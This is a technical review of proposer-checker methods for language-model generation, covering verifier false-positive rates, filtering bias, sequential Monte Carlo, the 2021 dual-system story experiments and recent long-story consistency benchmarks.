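- After one rejection, the chance that the task is an easy one has dropped from 58% to 17%, and 58% of the programs that pass are right.
- After two rejections it is 3%, and only 42% of the programs that pass are right.

If a hidden bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, the system should stop after two draws, even ignoring the computing that more draws would take. In measurements on actual programs, with a bug counted as four times as harmful as a correct program is useful, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four models shown. When bugs were counted as harmful enough, the best number was zero, meaning the model was not worth using. The same reasoning should apply to stories. A sentence that passes on the ninth draw probably comes from a point where the proposer tends to go wrong, so it deserves more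 suspicion than one that passes on the first.

### Two rates with one name

Both papers use the term "false-positive rate", but mostly for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues mainly report how often an accepted answer is wrong, which is $1 - a/s$. Iyengar reports how often the checker accepts a wrong answer, which is $f$. In the worked case above, the checker accepts 20% of wrong sentences, yet only 8% of accepted sentences are wrong, because most candidates were right.

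The two rates can move in opposite directions. In a result that Iyengar presents as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, $f$ rose with capability across 17 models on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls with capability. Both can happen because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder for a fixed set of tests to catch. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every right answer. With Iyengar's values for $f$, about 12% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

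Iyengar confirms the ceiling and refines the explanation of why $f$ rises. Some checkers return a score, and the system accepts anything above a threshold. Of 19 such checkers for mathematics, 16 let through more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers got through more often for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give. The larger model's answers, both right and wrong, had been scoring higher. Unit tests and constraint solvers have no threshold to reset. Anyone who swaps in a better proposer should therefore measure $f$ again.

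### When more judges lower precision

An obvious response to an unreliable checker is to ask several and go with the majority. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the chances that a majority of $k$ judges accepts a right and a wrong answer. The odds formula above then gives an exact condition, which Iyengar proves: $k$ judges lead to a lower ceiling than one if and only if

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

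A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges would give. It removes wrong answers that only a few judges would accept, but it is more likely than a single judge to let through wrong answers that most judges would accept.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of answers are right. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible, and each judge accepts these with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.05. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60%. Suppose every judge accepts the same 90% of right answers. The panel then accepts more wrong answers than a single judge but no more right ones, so the ceiling falls from 0.56 to 0.50. If each judge instead accepts any right answer with probability 0.6, a very large panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53 even though the panel also accepts more wrong answers.

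In tests with eight language models as judges, repeated judging raised success on one benchmark but not on another. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one judge call to nine lowered the ceiling for 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling and actual success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points. In the 2021 design, repeating the logical check would not help, because a solver always returns the same verdict on the same statements. Repeating the fact extraction might help, but only if the extractor's mistakes vary between attempts.

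### Filtering sentences and filtering stories

Instead of checking each sentence as it is written, a system could write a whole story, check it at the end and discard it if anything fails. The stories that pass keep their relative probabilities, so if the proposer is twice as likely to write one consistent story as another, the system outputs it twice as often. But *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that nothing limits the number of draws. If each of ten sentences passes with probability 0.725, a whole story passes 4% of the time, so the system writes about 250 sentences to get one story. Checking sentence by sentence takes about 14. The gap grows exponentially with the length of the story. Botta and colleagues work out an extreme case in which a model writes random binary digits and only a string of zeros passes. For 20 digits, checking complete strings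 takes about 21 million calls to the model on average, while checking each digit takes 40.

But the method that takes less computation produces a different mix of stories. Suppose that Mary is in the office and Daniel is carrying the apple. The proposer is equally likely to write that Daniel leaves the apple in the office or on the patio, and both sentences pass the check. In the next sentence, the proposer nearly always has Mary pick up the apple. If the apple is in the office, 90% of the proposer's continuations are consistent, but if it is on the patio, only the 10% in which Mary first walks there are.

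- Checking whole stories accepts an office story with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and a patio story with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Patio stories make up 10% of the output.
- Checking sentence by sentence settles the apple's place before the difficulty appears, and then redraws the next sentence until something passes. Patio stories make up 50% of the output.

With a limit of ten draws, the patio branch also fails outright 35% of the time. The mistake, if it was one, is in a sentence the program has already accepted, and the 2021 loop never revisits accepted sentences.

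The size of the distortion depends on the constraint. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, in which a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. There are 17 valid strings, and a model that writes digits at random should produce each with probability 1/17. Filtering digit by digit gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. In an example from Botta and colleagues, where the string only has to contain a zero, one string comes out twice as often as each of the others. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the program keeps an opening even when most of its likely continuations are errors, and so it amplifies texts that the model would rarely have written.

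In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to continue "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters, and used a program to block each token that would break the rule. One attempt stopped at "mortg", and another split a word to carry on, writing "US infl- ation is back". The program had allowed "mortg" and "infl" because neither was longer than five letters, even though "mortgage" and "inflation" are.

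Whether the distortion matters depends on the purpose. Botta and colleagues note that someone who wants a proof or a working program needs one good output and may not care how often others would have appeared. The distortion matters more in fiction. The checker doesn't assess style or plot, so only the proposer's probabilities steer the system toward text that reads naturally, and the filter changes those probabilities.

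### Many partial stories at once

Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods from statistics, corrects the mix without writing thousands of complete stories. The program keeps many partial texts, called particles, and extends them in parallel. For example, it might start with 100 partial stories about the apple, 50 in each branch. The proposer adds one sentence to each, and the checker removes those that fail, leaving about 45 office stories and 5 patio stories. The program then copies survivors at random until it has 100 again. About 90 of these have the apple in the office, which is the same mix that filtering complete stories would give.

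If the program instead redraws each sentence until it passes, it can correct the mix with weights. Let $s_i$ be the chance that a candidate for sentence $i$ passes, given the story before it. Sentence-by-sentence filtering divides the proposer's probability at every step by $s_i$, whereas whole-story filtering divides once, by the overall pass rate $Z$. For a story $x$ of $n$ sentences, this gives

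$$\frac{P_{\text{whole}}(x)}{P_{\text{stepwise}}(x)} = \frac{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n}{Z}.$$

Weighting each story by the product of its pass rates therefore restores the right proportions. The office stories get a weight of 0.9 and the patio stories 0.1. Lew and colleagues describe such a weight as a form of "hindsight", because it is lower for texts that proved hard to continue. No correction is necessary if the pass rate at each step is the same whatever came before, since the two methods then give the same stories.

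Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, combined the two ideas in a three-step loop. The program extends each partial text, updates its weight, and then resamples, copying texts with high weights and dropping those with low ones. Each extension can be a token or something longer. For Python programs it was a whole line, close to the sentence-sized steps of the 2021 design. The group tested the method with ten partial texts at a time, called particles, on four tasks: data-science code, database queries, goals for a planning program, and molecules. For database queries, a small Llama model scored 56% when the program only blocked ungrammatical tokens, 60% with weights added, and 62% with the full method, which also checked whether the columns in a query belonged to the right tables.

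Loula and colleagues call the gains from weighting modest. The extra checks on meaning, such as running a partial program on a test case, generally helped more. The researchers suggest the distortion may be milder in formal languages than in ordinary prose, so the result does not show how much weighting would help a story writer.

The method reproduces whole-text filtering exactly only in the limit of infinitely many particles, but better extensions bring it close with fewer. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) improved the extensions by looking ahead. With ordinary token blocking and 16 particles, about 5% of a model's function calls in the JSON format were still invalid. Ordinary blocking can fail because opening another bracket is always legal, so the text may reach its length limit before the brackets close. Dang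 and colleagues blocked every token from which no valid ending would fit within the limit, and all the calls became valid. This lookahead requires a constraint simple enough for a program to work out every possible ending in advance, so it works for formatting rules but not for open-ended stories.

None of this raises the ceiling, since a wrong sentence that the checker accepts keeps its full weight. Errors in judging unfinished texts can also build up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers that score how promising a partial text is. In one example, the model writes the letters a, b and c at random and c is forbidden, so a and b should be equally common. If the scores are 10% too high whenever a text ends in a, the system picks a about 52% of the time. This bias is small at each step, but its effect on the distribution of whole texts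 grows with the square root of their length.

Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the program backtrack. At each step it may add to the text or erase the latest part, with probabilities that depend on the language model and on the scores for partial texts. If an opening scored too high, the program tends to erase it once its continuations score badly. They prove that, run for long enough, this process produces complete texts in the right proportions even when the scores for partial texts are somewhat inaccurate, provided that the check on complete texts is correct.

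## The 2021 experiments on short stories and instructions

The formulas for proposing and filtering need values for $p$, $t$ and $f$, which only experiments can supply. Nye and colleagues tested the design on the machine-generated stories of bAbI, the human-written family stories of CLUTRR, and gSCAN, in which a program follows instructions on a grid. Their proposers were GPT-3, BART and a small network that they trained themselves. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and BART from 2019, so the raw error rates are out of date. The comparisons of the same proposer with and without a checker are still useful, but some are much stronger evidence than others, depending mostly on how the results were scored. The gSCAN results were scored against an answer key, and human readers judged some of the family stories, but several of the most striking numbers were scored by the same checker that had filtered the output.

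### Questions about the apple

bAbI has twenty types of question. Nye and colleagues used a type that asks where an object is and takes two facts to answer: who picked the object up, and where that person went afterwards. They put 200 of these questions to three systems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 29.0% |
| GPT-3, with an NLI model choosing among ten answers | 32.5% |
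| GPT-3 as translator, with the Python world model | 100% |

In the system that scored 100%, GPT-3 only translated, and the Python program worked out where the apple was. GPT-3 proposed no answers for the program to check, so the jump to 100% did not come from checking. The score shows that GPT-3 could translate bAbI's stock phrases and that the program's rules matched those used to generate the stories. With no mistakes in 200 questions, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. But a machine wrote the stories with a small vocabulary, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-3 could translate ordinary prose.

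Only the NLI system had to choose among proposed answers, and this barely helped. The two lower scores correspond to 58 and 65 correct answers out of 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores are low, since guessing at random among three places named in a story would be right a third of the time.

Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, tested a later version of GPT-3 on the same type of question. The model scored 60.8% when given a few examples and 72.2% when the examples also spelled out the reasoning. The two studies used different prompts, so the rise from 29.0% is not due only to the newer model, but it shows how quickly such baselines go out of date. When the later GPT-3 only translated the text and a logic program worked out the answer, the score was again 100%.

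Yang and colleagues also list networks that had scored between 99% and 100% on these questions after training on thousands of examples, so the 2021 system's accuracy was not new. Its advantage was that it needed only a handful of examples in a prompt, plus the hand-written program. They complain that the 2021 work concentrated on generating text and did not compare the method with existing models on the standard datasets, a criticism that seems fair for bAbI.

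### Fifty generated stories

Nye and colleagues then used the full loop to write new bAbI stories. In a set of 50 stories, every story needed at least one redraw, and the checker rejected 53.1% of the sentences GPT-3 generated. The pass rate $s$ was therefore 0.469, so each accepted sentence took a little over two draws on average.

In one story written with the checker, John picks up the apple in the bedroom and stays there while Mary, Sandra and Daniel walk between rooms, so the apple is still in the bedroom at the end. In the version GPT-3 wrote without the checker, John and Mary both take the apple, and the story ends with the apple in the office.

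The 53.1% is probably higher than the share of wrong sentences in an ordinary GPT-3 story, because it counts every candidate sentence drawn, and the system draws most often where GPT-3 does worst. Suppose that every candidate passes at half the points in a story, and only one in five passes at the other half. The first candidate then fails 40% of the time. But the difficult points take five draws each on average and the easy ones take one, so the checker rejects four of every six candidates, or 67%.

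The checker also rejected sentences that a reader might forgive, such as one that sends Mary to the office when she is already there, which is more clumsy than contradictory.

The finished stories are taken to be coherent because they passed the checker. This is less of a problem than it sounds for bAbI, because its stories contain little besides people, places and objects. The program tracks all three, so a story that passes can contain few other kinds of error.

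### Family stories, scored by their own checker

CLUTRR is harder material. People wrote its stories to test whether a program can work out unstated family relationships, and Nye and colleagues turned it into a writing test. Their proposer was BART, fine-tuned (trained further) on CLUTRR stories of two to four sentences. It continued stories from either dataset prompts, which came entirely from CLUTRR's test stories, or model prompts, in which only the first sentence came from CLUTRR and the system wrote the rest, up to a total of four sentences.

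With model prompts, the Z3 checker found no contradiction in 36.4% of the stories that BART wrote alone. When the checker also filtered the sentences, with up to ten draws for each, the share rose to 93.5%. With dataset prompts, it rose from 60% to 96.1%. A limit of five draws did nearly as well, at 88.3% with model prompts and 93.5% with dataset prompts. These percentages fit a sample of 77 stories (72 out of 77 is 93.5%), so the gain from five draws to ten probably depends on a handful of stories.

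Fine-tuning on stories of exactly this kind made BART a respectable baseline. Nye and colleagues call it a "best-case" version of the proposer working alone. CLUTRR's writers had to convey family relationships, so BART also learned to mention relatives constantly, and each mention could contradict an earlier one in a way the checker could catch. A checker that tracks only family ties would catch less in ordinary fiction, where most contradictions concern something else.

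The stories are also very short. With model prompts, 96.3% of single lines passed within ten draws. If that rate held independently for every line, a ten-sentence story would have a 69% chance of finishing without a failure, and a hundred-sentence story a 2% chance.

The larger problem is that the same checker both filtered and scored the stories, so any filter would do well by this measure. For example, a program that rejected every sentence containing the word "Tuesday" would increase the share of stories without that word, reaching 100% with enough draws. The rise from 36.4% to 93.5% shows that BART often wrote sentences that Z3 rejected and could usually find another that Z3 accepted, but not that the rejected sentences were wrong or the replacements right.

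### Why ten draws were not enough

The success formula assumes that every candidate has the same chance of passing, and the same figures can test this assumption. With model prompts, 71.9% of BART's lines passed without a redraw. If every candidate at every point in a story had that chance, all ten draws would fail with probability $0.281^{10}$, or about three times in a million. But 3.7% of lines were still failing after the tenth draw. Redraws at a given point are independent, so the pass rate must differ between points, and at some points the proposer's candidates rarely pass.

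The results for the smaller budget give an idea of how bad these traps are. The share of lines still without an acceptable sentence was 28.1% after one draw, 5.4% after five and 3.7% after ten. The first four redraws dealt with most of the failures, and the next five dealt with less than a third of those remaining. A simple model has two kinds of context. A share $h$ of contexts are traps, where each candidate passes with probability $q$, and in the rest it passes with probability $r$. After $n$ draws, the share of lines still failing is

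$$R_n = h(1-q)^n + (1-h)(1-r)^n.$$

The three measured values give $h \approx 0.08$, $q \approx 0.07$ and $r \approx 0.77$. About one context in twelve is a trap, in which only 7% of candidates pass. On these values, bringing the failures below 1% would take about 27 draws, compared with four if calculated from the average pass rate. The sample was small, and the good fit does not confirm the model because it has as many unknowns as there are measured values.

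BART may cause some of the traps by repeatedly generating the same names and the same wrong relationship. The fact extractor may cause others by misreading an early sentence and adding a false fact to the state. The checker will then reject correct candidates that contradict that fact.

The rules can also lead the solver to reject an ordinary family. Under one rule that Nye and colleagues print, any grandparent of a person's child must be that person's own parent, which ignores in-laws. Suppose Tracy is married to Tom, Aaron is their son, and Harold is Aaron's grandfather. The rule makes Harold the father of both Tracy and Tom, so husband and wife become brother and sister. Tom is then the brother of Aaron's mother, which makes him Aaron's uncle as well as his father, and another rule forbids that. The solver will therefore find this family impossible as long as it treats Tracy and Tom as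 two people.

If BART proposes the sentence about Harold after the other facts are in place, the checker wrongly rejects it. If a dataset prompt already describes such a family, the state is contradictory before BART writes anything, and every candidate will fail. The prompts may also contain real mistakes. Yang and colleagues used their logic program to check datasets and found "a significant amount of errors" in the original CLUTRR data. It is not known how many of the lines that keep failing do so for any of these reasons, but drawing more candidates would not fix a bad rule or a contradictory prompt.

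### What readers preferred

Nye and colleagues recruited 101 readers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to test whether the checker was correcting genuine errors. They excluded 21 who had failed a quiz on the instructions, answered more than one of five filler questions wrongly or finished too fast. That left 80 people in four groups, one for each combination of prompt type and checker (either Z3 with the family rules or the general-purpose NLI model).

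On each trial, a participant read a short prompt and two continuations and chose the one that "makes the most sense". One continuation was a BART sentence that the checker had rejected, and the other was the first redraw that the checker had accepted. Each participant completed 20 to 26 trials.

The table sets the readers' choices beside the checkers' scores for their own stories.

| Checker and prompts | Error-free stories, BART alone | Error-free stories, with checker | Readers preferring the accepted sentence |
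|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, dataset prompts | 60% | 96.1% | 84% |
| Z3, model prompts | 36.4% | 93.5% | 79% |
| NLI, dataset prompts | 57.1% | 100% | 51% |
| NLI, model prompts | 40.2% | 94.8% | 58% |

Readers strongly preferred the symbolic checker's corrections but had no clear preference for the NLI checker's. Neither the checkers' own counts nor their rejection rates reflected this difference. By their own counts, the two were equally successful, and when the prompts came from the dataset, the NLI checker counted all of its filtered stories as free of error. With those prompts, Z3 rejected 17.2% of BART's lines and the NLI model rejected 17.1%.

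The 95% intervals for the NLI results run from 40% to 64% with dataset prompts and from 48% to 68% with model prompts, so both include 50%. For the symbolic checker, Nye and colleagues report the same interval, 77% to 89%, for both results. That interval fits the 84% result, but 79% is almost at its lower end, so the interval given for the 79% result is probably a copying error. An interval of similar width centred on 79% would still be far above 50%.

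A little algebra turns the preferences into estimates of how good the checkers' decisions were. Let $b_r$ be the share of rejected sentences that really clash with the story, and $b_a$ the share of accepted replacements that do. Suppose that a reader picks the sound sentence whenever exactly one of the two is sound and otherwise chooses at random, and that the two sentences go wrong independently. The expected preference for the replacement is then

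$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b_r - b_a}{2}.$$

For the symbolic checker, the gap $b_r - b_a$ is 68 percentage points with dataset prompts and 58 with model prompts. If the assumptions hold, at least 58% of the sentences that Z3 rejected were real errors, since $b_a$ cannot be negative. Careless readers would move every preference toward 50%, so the true share may be much higher. Z3 may still have rejected a fair number of correct sentences.

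For the NLI checker, the gap is 2 points with dataset prompts and 16 with model prompts. A gap of zero would mean that the rejected sentences were no worse than the accepted ones. The acceptance rates $t$ and $f$ would then be equal, and the ceiling on success would be $p$, the same as without a checker. With dataset prompts, the NLI checker's gap was close to zero, yet it still gave the stories generated with it a perfect score.

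This comparison is the best evidence in the 2021 work that explicit rules can do something a learned checker could not, but the learned checker was a weak one. Nye and colleagues wrote roughly thirty rules for Z3 on the exact subject of the test. They used an off-the-shelf NLI model, with no training on families or stories, because they wanted a method that needs no further training. Earlier researchers had trained such models on contradictions from the relevant domain, and a checker of that kind might have done better. Nye and colleagues suggest training a neural checker on Z3's decisions, with the rejected sentences as examples of contradiction. They think it might learn to detect subtler problems than the rules can.

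#### What the 84% leaves out

Every trial came from a point where BART and the checker disagreed. This is a sensible way to test the corrections, but it gives little evidence of how much better a whole story would read. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System* reports in a footnote that the frequency of disagreement was 14% to 57% or more. The lower figure matches the share of lines that the Z3 system corrected with dataset prompts, and the higher matches the share of stories it corrected with model prompts.

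When the checker accepts BART's first sentence, the two systems produce the same text. If readers chose each version half the time on those identical lines, they would favour the dual-system version in about 55% of randomly chosen lines with dataset prompts and 57% with model prompts. The effect on complete stories would be larger, because one bad line can spoil a story, but nobody asked readers to compare complete stories.

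Readers may also have rejected a sentence for a fault that the checker missed. In one trial, Tracy has a daughter, Shantel, and a son, Aaron, and Harold takes his grandson Aaron to the zoo. The rejected continuation was "Harold's son Aaron didn't go because he was afraid of animals." Z3 can reject it with the same grandparent rule that causes trouble for married couples: if Aaron is Harold's child and Harold is Aaron's grandfather, Harold must be his own father. Readers can reject it without this reasoning, because the story has just described Aaron's trip to the zoo. The checker doesn't record who went where, and the experiment cannot show which of the two faults led readers to reject the sentence.

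In three of the four trials that Nye and colleagues print, the accepted replacement introduces a relative whom the story has never mentioned: an aunt named Beverly, a sister named Tracy and an uncle named Antonio. New characters pass the checker easily because they have no recorded relationships to contradict. In the fourth trial, the replacement has Harold's daughter Tracy go with him to the zoo, which fits the story fairly well. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, and the scores do not capture this behaviour. But a filter that favours new characters could slowly fill a long story with relatives who play no part in the plot, and a test with one new sentence per prompt would not detect that.

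The experiments did not measure the quality of the filtered stories. Participants judged only which sentence made more sense and did not rate style, plot or interest. Sentences that mention no relatives always pass the filter, so it may have pushed BART toward blander text, and the published scores would not reflect this.

Nye and colleagues expect the method to help most when a writer can state "a small number of mission-critical logical constraints", and much less for poetry or for subjects that need many rules. They also warn that a strict rule can do harm if it expresses a cultural expectation and someone misapplies it. The family rules come close to being an example, because they always treat a spouse's child as one's own.

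### Instructions on a grid

gSCAN comes closer to a clean test of filtering, because each task has a correct answer that does not depend on the checker. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, built it to find out whether neural networks can combine familiar words and actions in new ways. The program receives a small grid of coloured shapes and a command such as "walk to the big square", and it must output the exact series of turns, steps, pushes and pulls.

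Nye and colleagues took the network design for their proposer from *Think before you act* (Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt, 2020). From the same input, the network predicts which square of the grid contains the target and what series of actions will carry out the command. The checker runs the proposed actions in a simulator and accepts them only if the agent passes through the predicted target square and never leaves the grid. The agent does not have to stop at the target, because a command to push or pull an object means moving it somewhere else. The system first tests the network's most likely series of actions, and if that fails, it draws up to 50 others at random.

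Both predictions come from the same network, so either could be wrong. Nye and colleagues reasoned that a location is much easier to predict than a whole series of actions, so a mismatch usually means that the actions are wrong. Earlier results from Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt support this reasoning, since accuracy on complete action series was always somewhat lower than accuracy on locations. But when the predicted location is wrong, the checker rejects the correct actions and approves ones that lead to the wrong object.

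gSCAN has several test sets, most of which hold back some combination during training. The table gives the percentage of action series that were exactly right, for networks trained on 5,000 examples (2.5% of the training data) and on 20,000.

| Test set | What is new in the test | 5,000: alone | 5,000: with checker | 20,000: alone | 20,000: with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 57.2 | 74.7 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
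| Yellow squares | Commands that name the colour of a yellow square | 68.1 | 81.3 | 89.1 | 94.2 |
| Red squares | Red squares as targets | 64.9 | 78.1 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Relativity | "Small" for a circle that training never called small | 41.0 | 53.6 | 62.5 | 68.9 |
| Class inference | Pushing a heavy square after examples of pulling it | 68.1 | 76.2 | 89.4 | 96.6 |
| Novel direction | Targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
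| Adverb, one example | A new adverb after a single demonstration | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adverb to verb | A known adverb with a new verb | 20.8 | 21.8 | 19.9 | 21.4 |

On the random set, the checker raised accuracy by 17.5 points for the network trained on 5,000 examples and by 6.6 points for the one trained on 20,000. The second gain was smaller because the better network made fewer mistakes, but the checker cut those mistakes by 58%, compared with 41% for the weaker network. With the checker and 20,000 examples, a tenth of the training data, the system reached 95.2%, about the same as the 94.2% that Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt had reported for this network with all the data and no checker.

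The absolute accuracies call for some caution. Without the checker, the network trained on 5,000 examples scored 71.7% on the development set, which researchers use for tuning. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt describe that set as a small subset of the random test set, so it is hard to explain why the network scored 14 points lower, 57.2%, on the random test set. Accuracy on some of the other sets also varies widely between training runs. When Ruis and colleagues trained their own baseline three times, its accuracy on yellow squares averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 39 points. The checker's effect is more trustworthy than the absolute accuracies because it was measured by adding a filter to a network without retraining it, and because five of the eight sets show a clear gain at both training sizes.

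The bottom three rows show two limits of filtering. In the novel-direction set, the target lies to the south-west, and no training example had a target there. Ruis and colleagues' baseline had scored zero on this set even with all the training data. The network's chance $p$ of producing the right path is close to zero, so allowing up to 50 draws raised accuracy to only one task in ten thousand.

The checker can also miss mistakes in following adverbs. To walk "cautiously" in gSCAN, the agent must look both ways before each step by turning left, right, right and left again. If the network leaves out these turns and simply walks to the target, the path still goes through the predicted square, so the checker approves it. The system then never draws a second candidate, even if the next 50 would have included a correct one. A rule about how the agent moves could catch this mistake, but someone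 would have to write one for each adverb. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt had not expected their own method to help on the test sets that require new ways of moving, since it only improves the prediction of the target.

Yang and colleagues avoided both limits by dropping the filtering step. In their system, a language model translates each gSCAN problem into facts, and a logic program with rules for movement works out the answer. The system can therefore find the right path even when a network would be unlikely to propose it. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on the benchmark, though someone still had to write the rules.

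## Long stories: benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

A small model from 2019 wrote the family stories of 2021, which ended after four sentences. Current models write thousands of words and contradict themselves much less often, which leaves a checker less to correct. But a longer story also has more established facts to contradict. Since 2025, several groups have measured contradictions in long stories, mostly by having a language model search the finished text, so their numbers depend on how well language models find contradictions.

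### ConStory-Bench

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) presented ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They collected existing stories from seven public sources and had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, turn each one into a writing task. In 751 of the tasks, the writer gets only a minimal plot. In the others, it continues an opening (432), expands an outline (422) or connects a given beginning and ending (395).

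The judge is also o4-mini. It checks each story for 19 types of error in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, world-building, factual detail, and style. The types include changed eye colours, impossible travel times and abandoned plot threads. The judge picks out passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and must quote evidence for each error it reports. In one story, it flagged a box of books labelled as 1983 donations because a character remembered her grandmother giving them away in the late 1970s.

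The benchmark's main measure is consistency error density (CED), the number of detected errors per 10,000 words:

$$\text{CED} = \frac{\text{detected errors}}{\text{words}/10{,}000}$$

Li, Guo and colleagues compute this for each story and then average over stories. The table shows a few of the results.

| System | CED | Average words | Detected errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
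| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME (planning and memory system) | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |

GPT-5-Reasoning made one detected error per eleven or so full-length stories, and every other system made more errors per word. GPT-4o made as few errors per story, but only because it stopped after about 1,200 words.

Factual details and the timeline caused the most errors. Contradictions about geography came, on average, 31% of the story's length away from the statement they contradicted, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For dates, the average was 30%. An explicit record of facts should help most with these errors, since looking up a fact is as easy after 3,000 words as after 30. Slips in narrative perspective came only 5% of the story's length away from the text they contradicted, and a record of facts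 would do little to reduce them.

In stories by two Qwen models, the passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning that the models spread probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. A system could treat high entropy as a warning sign and check those passages more thoroughly. ConWriter, described below, does something similar.

### How much the judge misses

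To test the judge, Li, Guo and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The judge found 550 of them and raised 72 other alarms, for a recall of 55% and a precision of 88%. If those rates also held for GPT-5-Reasoning's stories, the model's true error rate would be $0.09 \times 0.884 / 0.55$, or about 0.14 errors per story, rather than the measured 0.09.

The rates probably do not carry over so directly. The 72 extra alarms amount to 0.36 per story, four times the total number of errors per story that the judge reported for GPT-5-Reasoning. Some of these alarms may have pointed to real errors that the Qwen model made by accident. The test also used stories full of errors, and the judge's precision could be quite different on stories with almost none.

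Two professional web novelists searched the same 200 stories and found far fewer of the planted errors. The paper gives their recall as 13.9% in a table and 17.1% in the text. But they were paid a dollar per story and finished in two days, or about five minutes per story if they worked eight-hour days, so their recall is weak evidence of what a careful editor would find.

The choice of judge and instructions can also change the results a great deal. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, adapted ConStory-Bench and tested newer models on stories of about 10,000 words. They measured a CED of 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ConWriter's developers measured 0.66 for the same DeepSeek model at 12,000 words. The stories themselves are unlikely to account for a ninefold difference. Wan and Chen had changed the judge's instructions,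 and most likely their judge reported more errors as a result. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Luna is less consistent than the older GPT-5.

Wan and Chen also point out that the benchmark's released code counts the types of error found in a story, not the individual errors. A story with five wrong ages scores the same as a story with one. When they counted every reported contradiction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's density rose from 6.2 to 9.3.

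Another problem with very long stories is that the number of errors a judge reports grows much more slowly than the text. For an early version of Wan and Chen's writing system, reported errors per word fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar amount again between 50,000 and 100,000. They attribute this to the judge's limited recall over long texts. They therefore count only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, but let the judge use the whole story as evidence.

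### Language models as detectors of plot holes

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested detection directly, using short human-written stories such as fairy tales and legends. They had a language model divide each story into three acts, choose a fact from the first act, and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In one altered story, some girls give the narrator a meal and leave, and he never sees them again, yet they are back in the room a few lines later. At least three people reviewed each altered story, and the researchers kept the roughly 70% that a majority considered contradictory. The final set has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words.

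Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, classified 76% of the stories correctly. Nine English undergraduates also scored 76% on a sample of 50 stories. An NLI model that compared the sentences in pairs scored 53%, barely better than guessing, because it found a contradiction in nearly every story. Two sentences that seem contradictory on their own are often compatible in context, which may also be why the NLI checker did so badly with readers in 2021.

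The researchers also built a set of 200 longer stories, averaging 2,703 words. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on these, with 61%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how useful a detector would be as a filter. As the formula for the ceiling showed, filtering multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by at most $t/f$, the acceptance rate for sound text divided by the rate for flawed text. The published precision and recall are enough to work out both rates:

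| Detector | Average length in words | $t$ | $f$ | $t/f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 731 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 731 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| o1 | 731 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Undergraduates | 731 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,703 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| o1 | 2,703 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.3 |

The verifier in the second row is another call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reviews each reported plot hole and dismisses the doubtful ones. This raised precision from 73% to 81%, but it would make the detector a worse filter, since flawed stories would pass more than twice as often. o1 rarely raised a false alarm, but it would also be a poor filter because it missed more than half of the flawed stories. Neither model would help much with the longer stories. If half the candidates were sound, filtering would raise the share of sound stories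 to about 60% at best.

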